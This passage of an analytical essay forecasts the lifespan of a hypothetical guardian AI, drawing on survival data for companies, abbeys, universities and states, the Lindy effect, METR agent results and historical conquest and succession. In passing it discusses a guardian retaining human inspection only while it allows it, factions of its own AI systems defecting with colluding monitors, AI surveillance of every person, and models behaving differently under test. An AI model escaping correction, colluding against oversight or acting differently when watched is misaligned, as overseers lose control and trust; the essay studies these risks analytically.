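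Kerr's count is therefore plausible, but it depends on what "intact" means. The French closed the University of Cologne in 1798, and it didn't reopen until 1919. Under the rule that Rost and colleagues used for abbeys, the modern university would count as a new institution. Applying that rule to every university would raise the estimated risk.

Universities seem to have been much less secure when they were new. By 1400, 18 of the first 50 had closed, although the oldest was only about 300 years old. If all 50 had existed for the full 300 years, the risk of closing would have been 0.12% a year. Most were much younger, so the real risk must have been higher. Either universities became safer with age, or the weaker ones closed early and the stronger ones remained.

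### Comparing the risks

The table compares these institutions with Arbesman's empires, assuming a constant risk for each. Every 1,000-year figure is an extrapolation, and the tiny ones should not be taken literally.

| Institution | Yearly risk of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed North American companies | 6.9% | 10 years | 0.1% | about 1 in 10^30 |
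| National constitutions | 3.6% | 19 years | 3% | about 1 in 10^16 |
| Ancient empires | 0.45% | 152 years | 63% | 1% |
| Benedictine abbeys | 0.18% | about 390 years | 84% | 17% |
| Abbeys, internal failures only | 0.06% | about 1,200 years | 94% | 56% |
| Universities active in 1520 | 0.05% | about 1,400 years | 95% | 61% |

The universities' failure rate is too low because it leaves out those that had already failed by 1520. It is still roughly 50 times the 0.001% a year that would give a guardian a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years. At the abbeys' overall rate, a guardian with a fifty-year term would have about a 9% chance of failing before the term ended.

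### The shelter of a state

Companies, abbeys and universities all depended on states, whose courts enforced their contracts and property rights and whose soldiers kept out invaders. An abbey could outlive the state around it if the next ruler respected its rights. Abbeys lasted 463 years on average, so many must have needed this more than once. The Church outlived the western Roman Empire, which had protected it, and found new protectors among the kingdoms that followed. A guardian AI would have no state above it, so it would have to provide this protection itself.

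States were also the main danger to abbeys. If nobody were powerful enough to seize a guardian, it would avoid most of the outside closures that ended 53% of the abbeys. The remaining rate of internal failure, 0.06% a year, is still a poor estimate of the guardian's risk, because abbeys kept it that low with outside help. Monks elected their abbot and could vote on important business, but the wider order also sent inspectors. Rost and colleagues say this outside control was important when an abbot and his monks enriched themselves together or neglected the abbey's finances. Someone could also reopen an abbey after it collapsed, so the 150 foundations came from only 119 abbeys.

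A guardian could be inspected by a stronger body or refounded only if its makers arranged for it. They could build several systems that check one another, as the abbeys did, but these might share the same flaw. They could also give humans the right to inspect and retire the guardian, but humans could use that right only as long as the guardian allowed it.

Constitutions have no protector above them either. Elkins and colleagues point out that a contract has an outside authority to enforce it, while a constitution lasts only if enough citizens or powerful people are prepared to resist a leader who breaks it. A written text helps them agree on what counts as a violation. Because constitutions lack an outside enforcer, they are the best comparison here for an institution with no outside protector, and they have one of the worst survival records. The comparison has limits, because a guardian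 could enforce its own mandate against everyone else. But nobody could enforce that mandate against the guardian, so if it began to break its own rules, citizens could agree that it had done so and still be unable to stop it.

### Does being small and modest help?

Abbeys and universities have outlasted empires, which might suggest that an institution lives longer if it is small, has little power and sticks to a narrow task. An invader gains little by destroying a university, and a king may find an abbey useful. The abbeys' history partly supports this, since wealth seems to have made them more attractive targets for governments that wanted money.

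Companies are evidence against the idea that small institutions with modest aims last longer. Most companies are small compared with a state and have a narrow purpose, yet they have the shortest lives in the table. Daepp and colleagues also found that companies that were larger when they entered the market tended to live longer. The Catholic Church has been large and ambitious for most of its history, and it has outlasted nearly every abbey.

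Ownership may explain more than size does about how long institutions last. Shareholders can sell a company whenever a buyer offers enough, and mergers and acquisitions are the largest cause of company death. Monks can't sell their abbey and divide the money, and they commit to it for life. Few people inside an abbey gain from ending it, except perhaps those who want to turn it into a collegiate church and own property. This explanation fits the companies and abbeys, but nobody has tested it across all these types of institution, which also differ in age, region and legal position.

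If this is correct, a guardian should have no owners who can sell it or redirect it for profit. Its makers could arrange that, and they could give it a narrow task, as the night-watchman proposal does. But they couldn't give it only modest power, because even a guardian that only prevented catastrophes would need to be able to overpower anyone trying to cause one. People would therefore have far more to gain from taking control of it than from seizing the lands of any abbey.

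## The Lindy effect: forecasting survival from age

The forecasts so far have applied the average risk of a whole class, such as empires or abbeys, to a new case. People relying on a guardian AI would also know how long it had already lasted, and they might well trust one that had run for 300 years over one switched on last week. This intuition matches the Lindy effect, the rule that the longer some kinds of things have lasted, the longer they can be expected to continue.

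The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where show-business people gathered at night. Albert Goldman described one of their theories in *Lindy's Law* (The New Republic, 1964). He wrote that a comedian's life expectancy on television was proportional to his total exposure, but in his example more exposure meant a shorter career. A comedian with a weekly show would probably not last beyond the first season, while one who kept to occasional specials might last into old age.

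The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982) for a different claim. He wrote that, on average, a person will go on to produce as much work as they have produced so far. Nassim Taleb extended the idea in *Antifragile* (2012) to anything without a natural upper limit on its lifespan. If a book has been in print for forty years, he expects it to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives ten more years, he expects another fifty. Taleb took this continued survival as a sign that the book was robust.

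### Turning the idea into a formula

Ord separates a broad version of the effect, in which expected future life rises with age, from narrow versions, which specify how much it rises. Any hazard rate that keeps falling produces the broad version. The narrow versions require a particular curve, which *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) connects to Pareto's law, a pattern also found in large fortunes.

Suppose something has already reached age t₀. Under a Pareto curve, its chance of reaching a later age t is

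S(t) = (t₀/t)^α

where the exponent α sets how fast the chance falls. The hazard rate at age t is α/t, so something twice as old has half the yearly risk. The average remaining life works out at t₀/(α − 1). If the average future is always p times the past, then 1/(α − 1) = p, so α = 1 + 1/p. Mandelbrot's rule has p = 1, which gives α = 2 and S(t) = (t₀/t)².

The other narrow version uses the median, the point by which half of such things will have ended. If the median future is always q times the past, then α = ln 2/ln(1 + q). When the median future equals the past, α = 1 and the formula becomes very simple:

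S(t) = t₀/t

A 100-year-old institution would have a one-in-two chance of reaching 200, a one-in-three chance of reaching 300, and a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1,000.

The two versions can't both be true. With α = 2, the average remaining life equals the age, but the median is only 41% of it, because a few very long lives pull up the average. With α = 1, very long lives are common enough to make the average infinite. Ord notes that such an average depends entirely on lifespans far longer than any in the data, so the median is safer to use. Even the median rule may hold only within a limited range of ages.

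### Learning about an unknown risk

Ord's main result is that a hazard rate can fall with age even if the thing itself doesn't get sturdier. His argument starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely a long run of successes is to end. Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion, putting each one back before drawing the next. If every possible proportion is equally likely beforehand, then after n white balls in a row the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2), which falls as n grows even though the urn's contents stay the same.

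The same thing happens in continuous time. Suppose a guardian has a constant hazard rate k, and all anyone knows is that k lies somewhere between 0 and K, with every value equally likely. If k were known, the chance of surviving to time t would be e^(−kt). Since it isn't, a forecaster has to average that chance over all the possible values:

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−kt) dk = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

Once Kt is large, e^(−Kt) is close to zero and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). Doubling the time then halves the chance of survival, which is the median rule again. The effective hazard, meaning the rate at which this averaged curve falls divided by its height, is

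1/t − K/(e^(Kt) − 1)

The expected hazard starts at K/2, the average of the possible hazards, and falls towards 1/t. The table sets K at 1% a year and compares the result with that for a guardian whose hazard is known to be 0.5%.

| Age | Chance of reaching it, hazard known to be 0.5% | Chance of reaching it, hazard unknown | Effective yearly risk at that age, hazard unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
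| 100 years | 61% | 63% | 0.42% |
| 1,000 years | 0.7% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | about 2 in 10^22 | 1% | 0.01% |

The guardian in the last two columns doesn't change, but its observers learn more about its hazard. A guardian with a hazard of 1% a year would have had only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years, while one with a hazard of 0.1% would have had a 37% chance. After 1,000 years without a failure, observers can almost rule out the higher figure.

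Ord shows that the effect can appear even when the guardian is getting weaker. If its hazard grows in proportion to its age, but nobody knows how steeply, the curve averaged over the possible rates ends up as a Pareto curve with α = 2. As the guardian survives, observers grow more confident that it is sturdy, and this outweighs their knowledge that it is wearing out. The effect disappears when the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in human old age, so a 90-year-old can't expect more remaining years than a 50-year-old.

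### Strengthening, learning and weeding out

Taleb explains the Lindy effect by proposing that some things gain strength from the shocks they survive. An institution might fix a weakness after each crisis, which would lower its own hazard, meaning its risk of ending at a given age. The average hazard of a population can also fall because its weakest members end first, even if no member becomes stronger.

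The institutions in the previous section show how strong this weeding out can be. In a group with equal numbers of listed companies, constitutions, empires, abbeys and universities, each with the constant risk estimated for its type, the average yearly risk starts at 2.2%. It falls to 0.24% after 100 years and 0.08% after 1,000, although no institution has become any safer. By then nearly all the companies and constitutions have gone, and most of the survivors are universities.

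These explanations lead to different advice. Exposing a new guardian to manageable shocks makes sense if guardians strengthen with experience, but it wouldn't help if the old ones were simply sturdy from the start. Survival data alone can't distinguish between the two. Ord says that an observer would need to inspect individual objects closely or run repeated experiments on one of them. Copies of a guardian might allow such experiments, if the guardian behaved the same way in a test as in its real job.

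Backup copies could also make age less informative. In *The relative tail of longevity and the mean remaining lifetime*, Finkelstein and Vaupel describe simulations of the share of life that comes after reproduction. Greater differences between individuals increased this share, while spare parts and the ability to repair damage reduced it. If something similar holds for machines, a guardian with many backups might live longer than one without, but its old age would be weaker evidence that it will last much longer.

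Some populations show no Lindy effect. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems*, proposes testing for the effect by plotting the share of a group still surviving against age and seeing which axes make the line straightest. Ordinary axes suggest ageing, a logarithmic scale for survival suggests constant risk, and logarithmic scales for both survival and age suggest the Lindy effect. Constant risk was the best fit for fossil genera of even-toed hoofed mammals, such as antelopes and pigs, which means an old genus was as likely to die out as a young one. Most other orders of mammals gave the same result.

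States seem closer to the mammals than to Taleb's books, since the studies of their lifespans found risks that were constant or rising with age. This limits what a forecaster can learn from one state's long survival. The average risk can be estimated from hundreds of other states, so one more century for one of them changes the estimate very little. Age is most informative when there are no comparable cases, as would be true of a guardian.

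### When the effect fades

The unknown-hazard argument works only if the hazard rate k can be arbitrarily close to zero. If k is certainly above some floor ε, the survival curve eventually falls exponentially, and extra age stops improving the odds of further survival. In the earlier formula, the floor multiplies the chance of surviving from t₀ to t by roughly e^(−ε(t − t₀)).

The median rule gives something 1,000 years old a 10% chance of reaching 10,000. A hazard floor of 0.01% a year reduces this chance to about 4%, and a floor of 0.1% reduces it to about 1 in 80,000. We can't tell from a 1,000-year record which floor is right, since such a record is fairly likely even at a hazard of 0.1% a year.

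The result also depends on how plausible the forecaster finds very low hazards. Under Ord's uniform assumption, a hazard between 0 and 0.001% is just as likely as one between 0.5% and 0.501%. A forecaster who thinks such tiny hazards are much harder to achieve might instead let the probability fall in proportion to k as k approaches zero. The long-run exponent then becomes 2 instead of 1, and the chance of very long survival is far smaller. Two forecasters with the same information about a guardian's age and record can therefore give it very different chances of surviving the next 10,000 years.

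### Gott's interval

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived a similar rule from a different argument. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall would have three times its current age left to stand, and at the end, a third of its current age. He therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting at least another two years and eight months but no more than another 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

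Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). The principle is named after Copernicus, who removed the Earth from its special place at the centre of the universe. An observer who assumes with 95% confidence that the present falls in the middle 95% of something's life can conclude, with the same confidence, that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. The chance that the future is at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y), which is equivalent to the median rule, S(t) = t₀/t.

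Gott tested his 95% interval on 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. His *Space Longevity* reports a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided and assuming that nobody would still be in office past the age of 100. That is very close to 95%, but the interval is so wide that its top is 1,521 times its bottom. Ord also shows that guesses of this kind can be right on average without being any good. If someone guessed each person's remaining life every year by setting it equal to their age, half the guesses would be too high and half too low, but most would be badly wrong.

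Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that Gott's reasoning is flawed. It works for a visitor who finds the Wall standing and has no idea when it went up, but Gott knew that it went up in 1961, so he knew its age. He should have started from what he already believed about how long such a wall might last, and ruled out only the lifespans shorter than eight years. Gott's rule gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150.

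In a 2008 sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves concluded that the rule is suitable only for things with no identifiable time scale. He had doubted in the first paper that human institutions qualify, because their managers and supporters change with each generation, about every 30 years. A guardian AI wouldn't have generations of staff, so this objection wouldn't apply to it. But it might have other time scales, such as the interval between upgrades, the working life of its hardware or the length of its mandate, and a forecaster who knows any of these should use them.

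### A ten-year-old guardian and a thousand-year-old church

The median rule is still a reasonable starting point when we know only a thing's age. It gives a 10-year-old guardian a 0.1% chance of reaching 10,000 years, and a 1,000-year-old church a 10% chance. Gott's 95% interval for remaining life runs from about three months to 390 years for the guardian, and from about 26 to 39,000 years for the church.

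The percentages depend heavily on the exponent. Ord describes another mechanism, proposed by Taleb in 2021, which gives a stronger effect than the median rule. In this model, something's health drifts up and down at random, and it dies when its health hits a minimum. Anything that has lasted a long time has probably drifted far above the minimum. The exponent is then 1/2, and the median remaining life is three times the age.

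| Rule | Exponent | Guardian aged 10 reaches 10,000 | Church aged 1,000 reaches 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average future equals the past | 2 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Median future equals the past | 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Median future is three times the past | 1/2 | 3% | 32% |

A guardian would need a very long track record before its age alone could justify much confidence. Under the median rule, it would have to be 450 years old to have a 90% chance of lasting another 50 years, and 90,000 years old to have the same chance of lasting another 10,000. People would also have to depend on the guardian while they waited. Any confidence in a young guardian would have to come mostly from knowledge of how it works.

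### The first day

When a guardian starts, its age is zero (t₀ = 0), so the median rule predicts that it will end at once. After one day, the rule predicts one more day. The rule fails at these ages, so its predictions give no reason to expect an early disaster. A Pareto curve starts from a minimum lifetime, which someone has to choose.

In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) applied the Lindy effect to signals from alien technology and had to choose a minimum lifespan. They chose one year. With the equivalent of α = 2, this means 95% of signals last less than about 4.5 years. A minimum of 100 years would have raised that figure to about 450 years without any new evidence about aliens.

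Laplace's formula doesn't solve the problem either. With no record (n = 0), it gives a one in two chance of failure on the next draw. A new guardian would therefore have a 50% chance of surviving its first year if each year is treated as a draw, but only a 1 in 366 chance if each day is.

A forecast for the first day therefore needs outside information about the risk. *The Median Residual Lifetime* identifies the one family of survival curves in which median remaining life rises linearly with age and can start above zero. These curves come from assuming that the hazard is constant but unknown, then averaging over its possible values with a gamma distribution, which can be hump-shaped or steadily falling. In the simplest case, the chance that a new guardian reaches age t is s/(s + t), where 1/s is the average hazard the forecaster expects. In effect, the forecaster credits the new guardian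 with s years of clean record.

With the ancient empires' hazard as that average, s is 220 years, and a new guardian has about a 2.2% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Ten years of safe operation would raise that chance only to about 2.3%. The guardian's own record hardly matters until it has lasted a century or more, and before then the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of s.

### Borrowing the age of something older

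Perhaps a guardian's age could include the age of something it continues. Its makers might give it rules that people have accepted for thousands of years, such as a ban on murder, or place it under the authority of a centuries-old state. Taleb holds that the Lindy effect applies at every level, to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Ord disagrees, pointing out that radioactive isotopes as a whole show the effect while no single isotope does. So the age of a category may be of little help in predicting how long a new member of it will last.

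An older thing's record of survival should count in a forecast about a guardian AI only for dangers that the older thing faced in the same form. The age of the ban on murder is evidence that people will keep wanting it, not that a machine will keep enforcing it correctly. A state's long survival under human officials is some evidence about its laws and its enemies, but much weaker evidence about what happens once it hands its defence to an AI system. Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years by Gott's figure, which suggests that natural disasters rarely wipe out the species but is no evidence about engineered pathogens or errors in the guardian's software.

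Upgrades also make it unclear what age to use for a single guardian. If it replaced its software after 300 years, it might keep its record against outside attack, as long as its defences hadn't changed. Its record against hidden flaws in the software would start again from zero. A guardian that improved itself every few years might never build up a long record against such flaws, however long it had kept the same name.

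### AI agents on long tasks

Some survival data on AI systems already exists, though over very short periods. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tests AI agents on software and reasoning tasks and ranks each task by how long it takes a human. Ord's essay *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* suggested that an agent faces a constant risk of failure as a task goes on, since a longer task has more steps at which it can go wrong. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

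In February 2026 Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, also written k but unrelated to the hazard rate above. A value of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means that risk falls over time. Every AI model had a k below 1, with most near 0.6, and humans on the same tasks had a k of about 0.37. Newer models had a lower risk throughout, but their k had hardly changed.

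The difference is large on long tasks. Suppose an agent and a human both succeed half the time on tasks of a certain length. On tasks ten times as long, a constant risk would give a success rate of 0.1%, while a k of 0.6 would give about 6% and a k of 0.37 about 20%. On very short tasks, however, a lower k means more failures.

This looks like a Lindy effect in AI systems, but it doesn't measure how long an AI institution would last. The time in METR's data is how long a human needs for the task, not how long the agent has been running. The curve also combines many separate tasks, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. That variation can produce a falling hazard, just as a mixture of institutions can. A guardian would also have to avoid theft, sabotage and changes in its own aims indefinitely, whereas an agent in this data fails only by not finishing a task.

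Even for tasks, the data provide little evidence about very high reliability. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, yet the two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the task length at which an agent's success rate drops below 99%. A 99% success rate would be far too low for a guardian that had to make the right decision every day, since it would fail three or four times in its first year on average.

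## Conquest, disaster and the guardian without rivals

A forecaster can learn very little from the age of a new guardian AI, so the forecast must be based on what might end it. Conquest is the most obvious way for a state to end, but a guardian that had become a singleton would have no rival strong enough to conquer it. How much longer we should expect it to last as a result depends on how many states were conquered and how many broke down from within.

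### Counting conquests

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal writes in *State Death* that nearly half of the states on a world map of 1816 no longer exist. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. Each state therefore had roughly a 0.5% chance of disappearing each year, close to the 0.45% for Arbesman's ancient empires. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently.

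After 1945, violent deaths of states almost stopped. Fazal mainly credits a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and helped to write into the UN Charter, though she also mentions nuclear weapons and the growth of trade. So states became much safer without any becoming a singleton. But the norm lasts only while countries enforce it, and she considers Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine its most serious test since the Second World War.

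Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, while states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die. Austria, Prussia and Russia, for example, divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. The history of states therefore gives little reason to share the expectation of a guardian's supporters that its power will keep it safe, unless the guardian is so powerful that it has no rivals.

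Fazal's figures can't show what share of states died from internal causes, because she defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. The collapse of Somalia's government in 1991 doesn't count as a state death by this definition, because no other country took over. Kemp's MOROS data have the opposite problem, since a palace coup can count as the end of a state.

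Political scientists have also missed many conquests. The standard list of states, from the Correlates of War project, included only states that had diplomatic relations with Britain and France, as Griffiths and Butcher (2013) point out in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*. That rule tends to leave out the states most likely to be conquered. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened embassies there, and Fazal notes that withholding diplomatic relations in this way often came before an invasion. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, list 482 states that existed between 1816 and 2016. They added 120 of these in the latest version, all of which had ended by 1944.

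They also record how each state ended, with separate categories for colonisation, conquest, voluntary unification, break-up and partition by outside powers. The right category isn't always clear. They give nine small German states the same end date, 18 August 1866, when Prussia and its allies signed a treaty to form a federation. Prussia had just won a war against Austria and several other German states, so its smaller neighbours may not have felt free to refuse. The *GGO states codebook* borrows the same categories and uses Croatia's union with Hungary in 1102 as an example of voluntary unification, although historians still argue about whether Hungary conquered it.

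### A simulation of conquest and collapse

A computer model gives a cleaner split. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulates Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE as a grid of regions. Each state has farmers, and warriors who live off the farmers' surplus. Every two years a state can attack regions along its border, and it takes a region if it can send at least 20% more warriors there than the current owner can. Distant warriors need more supplies, which limits how far the state can expand.

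When a state stops expanding, its warrior class keeps growing. Once the warriors in any region reach 85% of the number that region can support, the state splits in two and the halves fight a civil war. Bennett took this idea from theories of elite overproduction.

About 30% of the simulated states collapsed in this way, and other states annexed the rest. The larger a state was, the fewer rivals could invade it and the more likely it was to collapse from within. The largest empires all collapsed this way, and they didn't last correspondingly longer than smaller states. A state that began on thinly populated land, with no neighbours, took about 500 years to reach its crisis, while states that formed out of an earlier collapse took only about 200 because they started with more people.

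Some of these results follow from the way Bennett built the model. Farming states in it can end only through conquest by another farming state or collapse from within. Plague and famine can't end them, and nomads can't conquer them, although the Mongols conquered China. All the states are equally competent, and none can reform its way out of a crisis. Any state too strong for its neighbours to conquer was therefore bound to collapse from within eventually.

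The 30% came out of the simulation's geography and wars and wasn't an input, though a different crisis threshold might have produced a different number. Bennett compared the simulation with records of where real states were, how large they grew and how long they lasted. The simulation explained 73% of the variation in where states were over the 3,000 years. He didn't compare it with records of how they ended, so the split between conquest and collapse is an untested prediction.

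The model also fills Europe after 500 CE with a few huge states like those of East Asia, but the real Europe had many small competing ones. That may make internal collapse look too common in the later centuries. The finding that larger states didn't last longer has better support, since it also appears in the Cliopatria maps of real states.

### Taking conquest out of the sum

If the ancient empires died in the same proportions, conquest made up 70% of their 0.45% yearly hazard. Removing it would leave a hazard of about 0.14% a year and raise the mean lifespan from 220 years to about 730. A guardian with that hazard would have a 26% chance of lasting 1,000 years, up from 1%. Its chance of failing during a fifty-year term would fall from 20% to about 7%. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years would still be only about 1 in 800,000.

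Even this improvement may be an overestimate. A guardian would resemble the largest simulated empires more than the average simulated state, and removing conquest would not have saved those empires, because none of them was destroyed by a rival.

The sum is also correct only if the causes are independent, meaning that a state which escapes conquest has the same internal risk as before. Nobody can observe this directly, because there is no way to find out when a conquered state would have collapsed by itself.

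One reason to doubt it is that conquerors often pick states that are already failing. In Poland before the partitions, a single member of parliament could block any law, and the state had barely functioned for decades. If half of the conquered states were about to collapse anyway, removing conquest would cut the total hazard by only 35%.

Rivals can also force a state to stay in working order. A government that fears invasion has to collect taxes, maintain an army and correct at least its worst mistakes. In Bennett's model, a state improves its army when it meets a rival with a better one. When he removed the threat from steppe nomads, very large states no longer appeared. Bennett built the military response to rivals into the model, so the model illustrates the idea without testing it. The economist Robin Hanson fears that a world government would rot without competitors.

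The decades since 1945 offer some evidence on whether safety from conquest leads to decay. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that secure borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep out invaders. He ruled for 32 years, and the country survived throughout. But Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has been a stable democracy ever since, so safety from conquest doesn't always lead to decay.

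Hostile neighbours can also make internal breakdown more likely. According to Fazal, outside leaders have in several cases prolonged a war to weaken an unstable government, as South Africa did when it intervened in Angola's civil war in the 1980s. A state without rivals wouldn't face this interference, so its risk of internal breakdown might even fall. The table shows how much the result depends on which effect is stronger.

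| If conquest stops and... | Remaining yearly risk | Mean life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| internal risk stays the same | 0.14% | 730 years | 26% |
| internal risk doubles | 0.27% | 370 years | 7% |
| half of the conquered states collapse anyway | 0.30% | 340 years | 5% |
| internal risk halves | 0.07% | 1,470 years | 51% |

If the internal risk rose to a little over three times its old level, a state would gain nothing from the end of conquest.

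### Japan and China

Tokugawa Japan is probably the closest historical example of a state without rivals. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, governed from 1603 to 1868. They allowed very little foreign contact for most of that time and fought no major foreign war. Finnveden and colleagues mention in their report for Forethought that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its isolation. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government hurried to rearm. No foreign power conquered Japan, but fifteen years later domains in the south-west, which had kept their own soldiers, overthrew the government.

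The shogunate lasted 265 years, a little longer than the average ancient empire but much less than 730 years. It had let its defences decline, as we would expect from the argument about rivals, and this did it little harm until rivals arrived. A true singleton would have no foreign fleet to fear, so it might survive that kind of decline for much longer. But the shogunate was already struggling with debt and had suffered a severe famine in the 1830s, so it might not have lasted much longer even if the Americans had stayed away.

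Imperial China at its height had no settled neighbour of comparable size, though it was never completely safe from attack from the steppe. The Mongols conquered it in the thirteenth century and the Manchus in the seventeenth. But rebels did much of the damage even to the strongest dynasties. A huge uprising broke the power of the Tang, and a former rebel commander deposed the last emperor in 907, ending the dynasty after 289 years. Rebels took Beijing in 1644, 276 years into Ming rule, and the Manchus marched in weeks later. The Qin and the Sui each united China but fell to rebellions within 40 years.

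None of these five governments lasted 290 years. If their yearly risk had been 0.14%, each would have had about a two in three chance of lasting that long, and the chance of all five falling short would have been about 1 in 270. Five hand-picked cases can't prove much, especially when the 290-year threshold comes from the cases themselves, but they provide no evidence that having few rivals triples a state's lifespan.

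After a Chinese dynasty fell, somebody usually put the empire back together. Smaller states can return too. Fazal estimates that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and Poland returned after more than a century. People who relied on a guardian AI couldn't count on a revival, because the catastrophe it was meant to prevent might happen while it was gone.

### Asteroids, eruptions and the sun

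Natural disasters could also end a guardian that had no rivals. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of wiping out humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. At that rate, humanity would have a 99% chance of getting through the next 10,000 years but only a 37% chance of getting through the next million. A guardian meant to last a million years would therefore have to withstand natural disasters better than humanity can now.

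They think it could be, because with its copies spread around the world, only worldwide disasters would threaten the institution, mainly asteroid or comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and pandemics. Germs can't infect computers. Impacts and eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by throwing up dust that blocks out the sun for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. An AI civilisation could get through those years on nuclear power or stored energy.

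A large enough object hitting the Earth could melt its surface, but such objects are very rare. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, and even that did most of its global damage through the atmosphere. Finnveden and colleagues also expect future technology to be good at finding and deflecting asteroids. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so the institution would have to move into space, but it would have at least a billion years to do that.

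This argument is convincing about the survival of the machines, but a guardian AI also has to protect people, who catch diseases and need food that grows in sunlight. If the guardian survived in its bunkers while most of humanity starved under a dust cloud, it would have failed at its job. It would need to store food for billions of people, or produce it without the sun, which is much harder than keeping some computers running.

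### How a dominant institution could hold off challengers

Finnveden and colleagues also consider human challengers and disloyal AI systems. Nobody could bring down a dominant institution by going on strike, because its own loyal systems would do all its essential work. Opponents would have to take harmful action while those systems watched them. A serious plot usually takes many steps, which would give the systems many chances to notice it. When the institution discovered a mistake, it could change its methods to make that mistake less likely.

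At the extreme, one AI system would watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output at the time. Finnveden and colleagues still expect such monitoring to become affordable, because the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade and advanced AI could make the world far richer.

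They doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it, and from escaping into space, where they could build a rival civilisation. It might also have to ban any AI more capable than its own. It could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

Finnveden and colleagues allow for two main exceptions. An alien civilisation might be more powerful than the institution when they first meet, although the best models they know of suggest that such a meeting is probably billions of years away. The universe will also eventually run out of usable energy. Neither exception matters much to a guardian that has to last 10,000 years, or even a million.

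### Rivals from within

Rivals could also appear inside the guardian's own domain, which is a much nearer danger. In Bennett's model, every state except the few he placed on the map at the start begins as part of an older one. A civil war splits one army into two, which then fight each other as foreign states do. The Tokugawa shogunate fell to domains it had ruled for two and a half centuries. If a guardian AI split, each part would face a rival with the same technology and detailed knowledge of its defences.

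The dominance argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the institution's AI systems stay loyal. If some of them came to interpret the mandate differently from the others, they would already have access to weapons, factories and surveillance, and any watchers with the same flaw might side with them. Spreading copies around the world protects a guardian from asteroids, but here it would make matters worse by giving each faction a base from which to rebuild.

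Expanding into space would make a split harder to prevent. Messages between neighbouring stars take years, so nobody on Earth could closely supervise a colony. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that every colony could carry an identical, perfectly preserved set of rules for settling disagreements. This would work as long as both sides followed the rules, but a colony that stopped might have centuries to arm itself before anyone found out.

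The humans under a guardian could become rivals too. The proposed night-watchman ASI would leave the major powers in place and let other AI systems keep advancing, so it would have strong potential challengers under it, as the shogunate did. It could reduce that danger by taking more power, but its founders want it to do as little as possible beyond preventing catastrophes. A forecaster who removes conquest from the empires' 0.45% therefore has to add something back for challengers the guardian has allowed to grow and for civil war among its own systems. There is no historical estimate for the risk of such a civil war.

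## Succession, coups and disloyal staff

Challengers inside a state get one of their best chances when its ruler dies. Russia and its allies were close to defeating Prussia when Empress Elizabeth died in January 1762. Her nephew and heir, Peter III, admired the Prussian king, so he made peace and gave back everything Russia had conquered. Six months into his reign, his wife Catherine overthrew him with the help of his own guards regiments in the capital, and he died in custody about a week later. The Russian state survived, but Elizabeth's death had reversed its foreign policy.

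A guardian AI wouldn't grow old and die, but it might still face some form of succession problems and disloyalty, because its makers would probably replace it with newer versions and it would depend on other systems to carry out its orders.

### Heirs and supporters

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) describe a dilemma that every autocrat faces. Generals, ministers and nobles support him largely because he rewards them. If he has no clear heir, they can't count on those rewards after his death, so as he ages they prepare to fight over the succession, and some may strike first. Kokkonen and Sundell call this the coordination problem, because most of the supporters want to keep the regime but can't agree on whom to back. Naming an heir solves it but creates the crown-prince problem. The heir now has followers and takes power as soon as the ruler is gone, so he has a strong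 reason to overthrow the ruler rather than wait for him to die.

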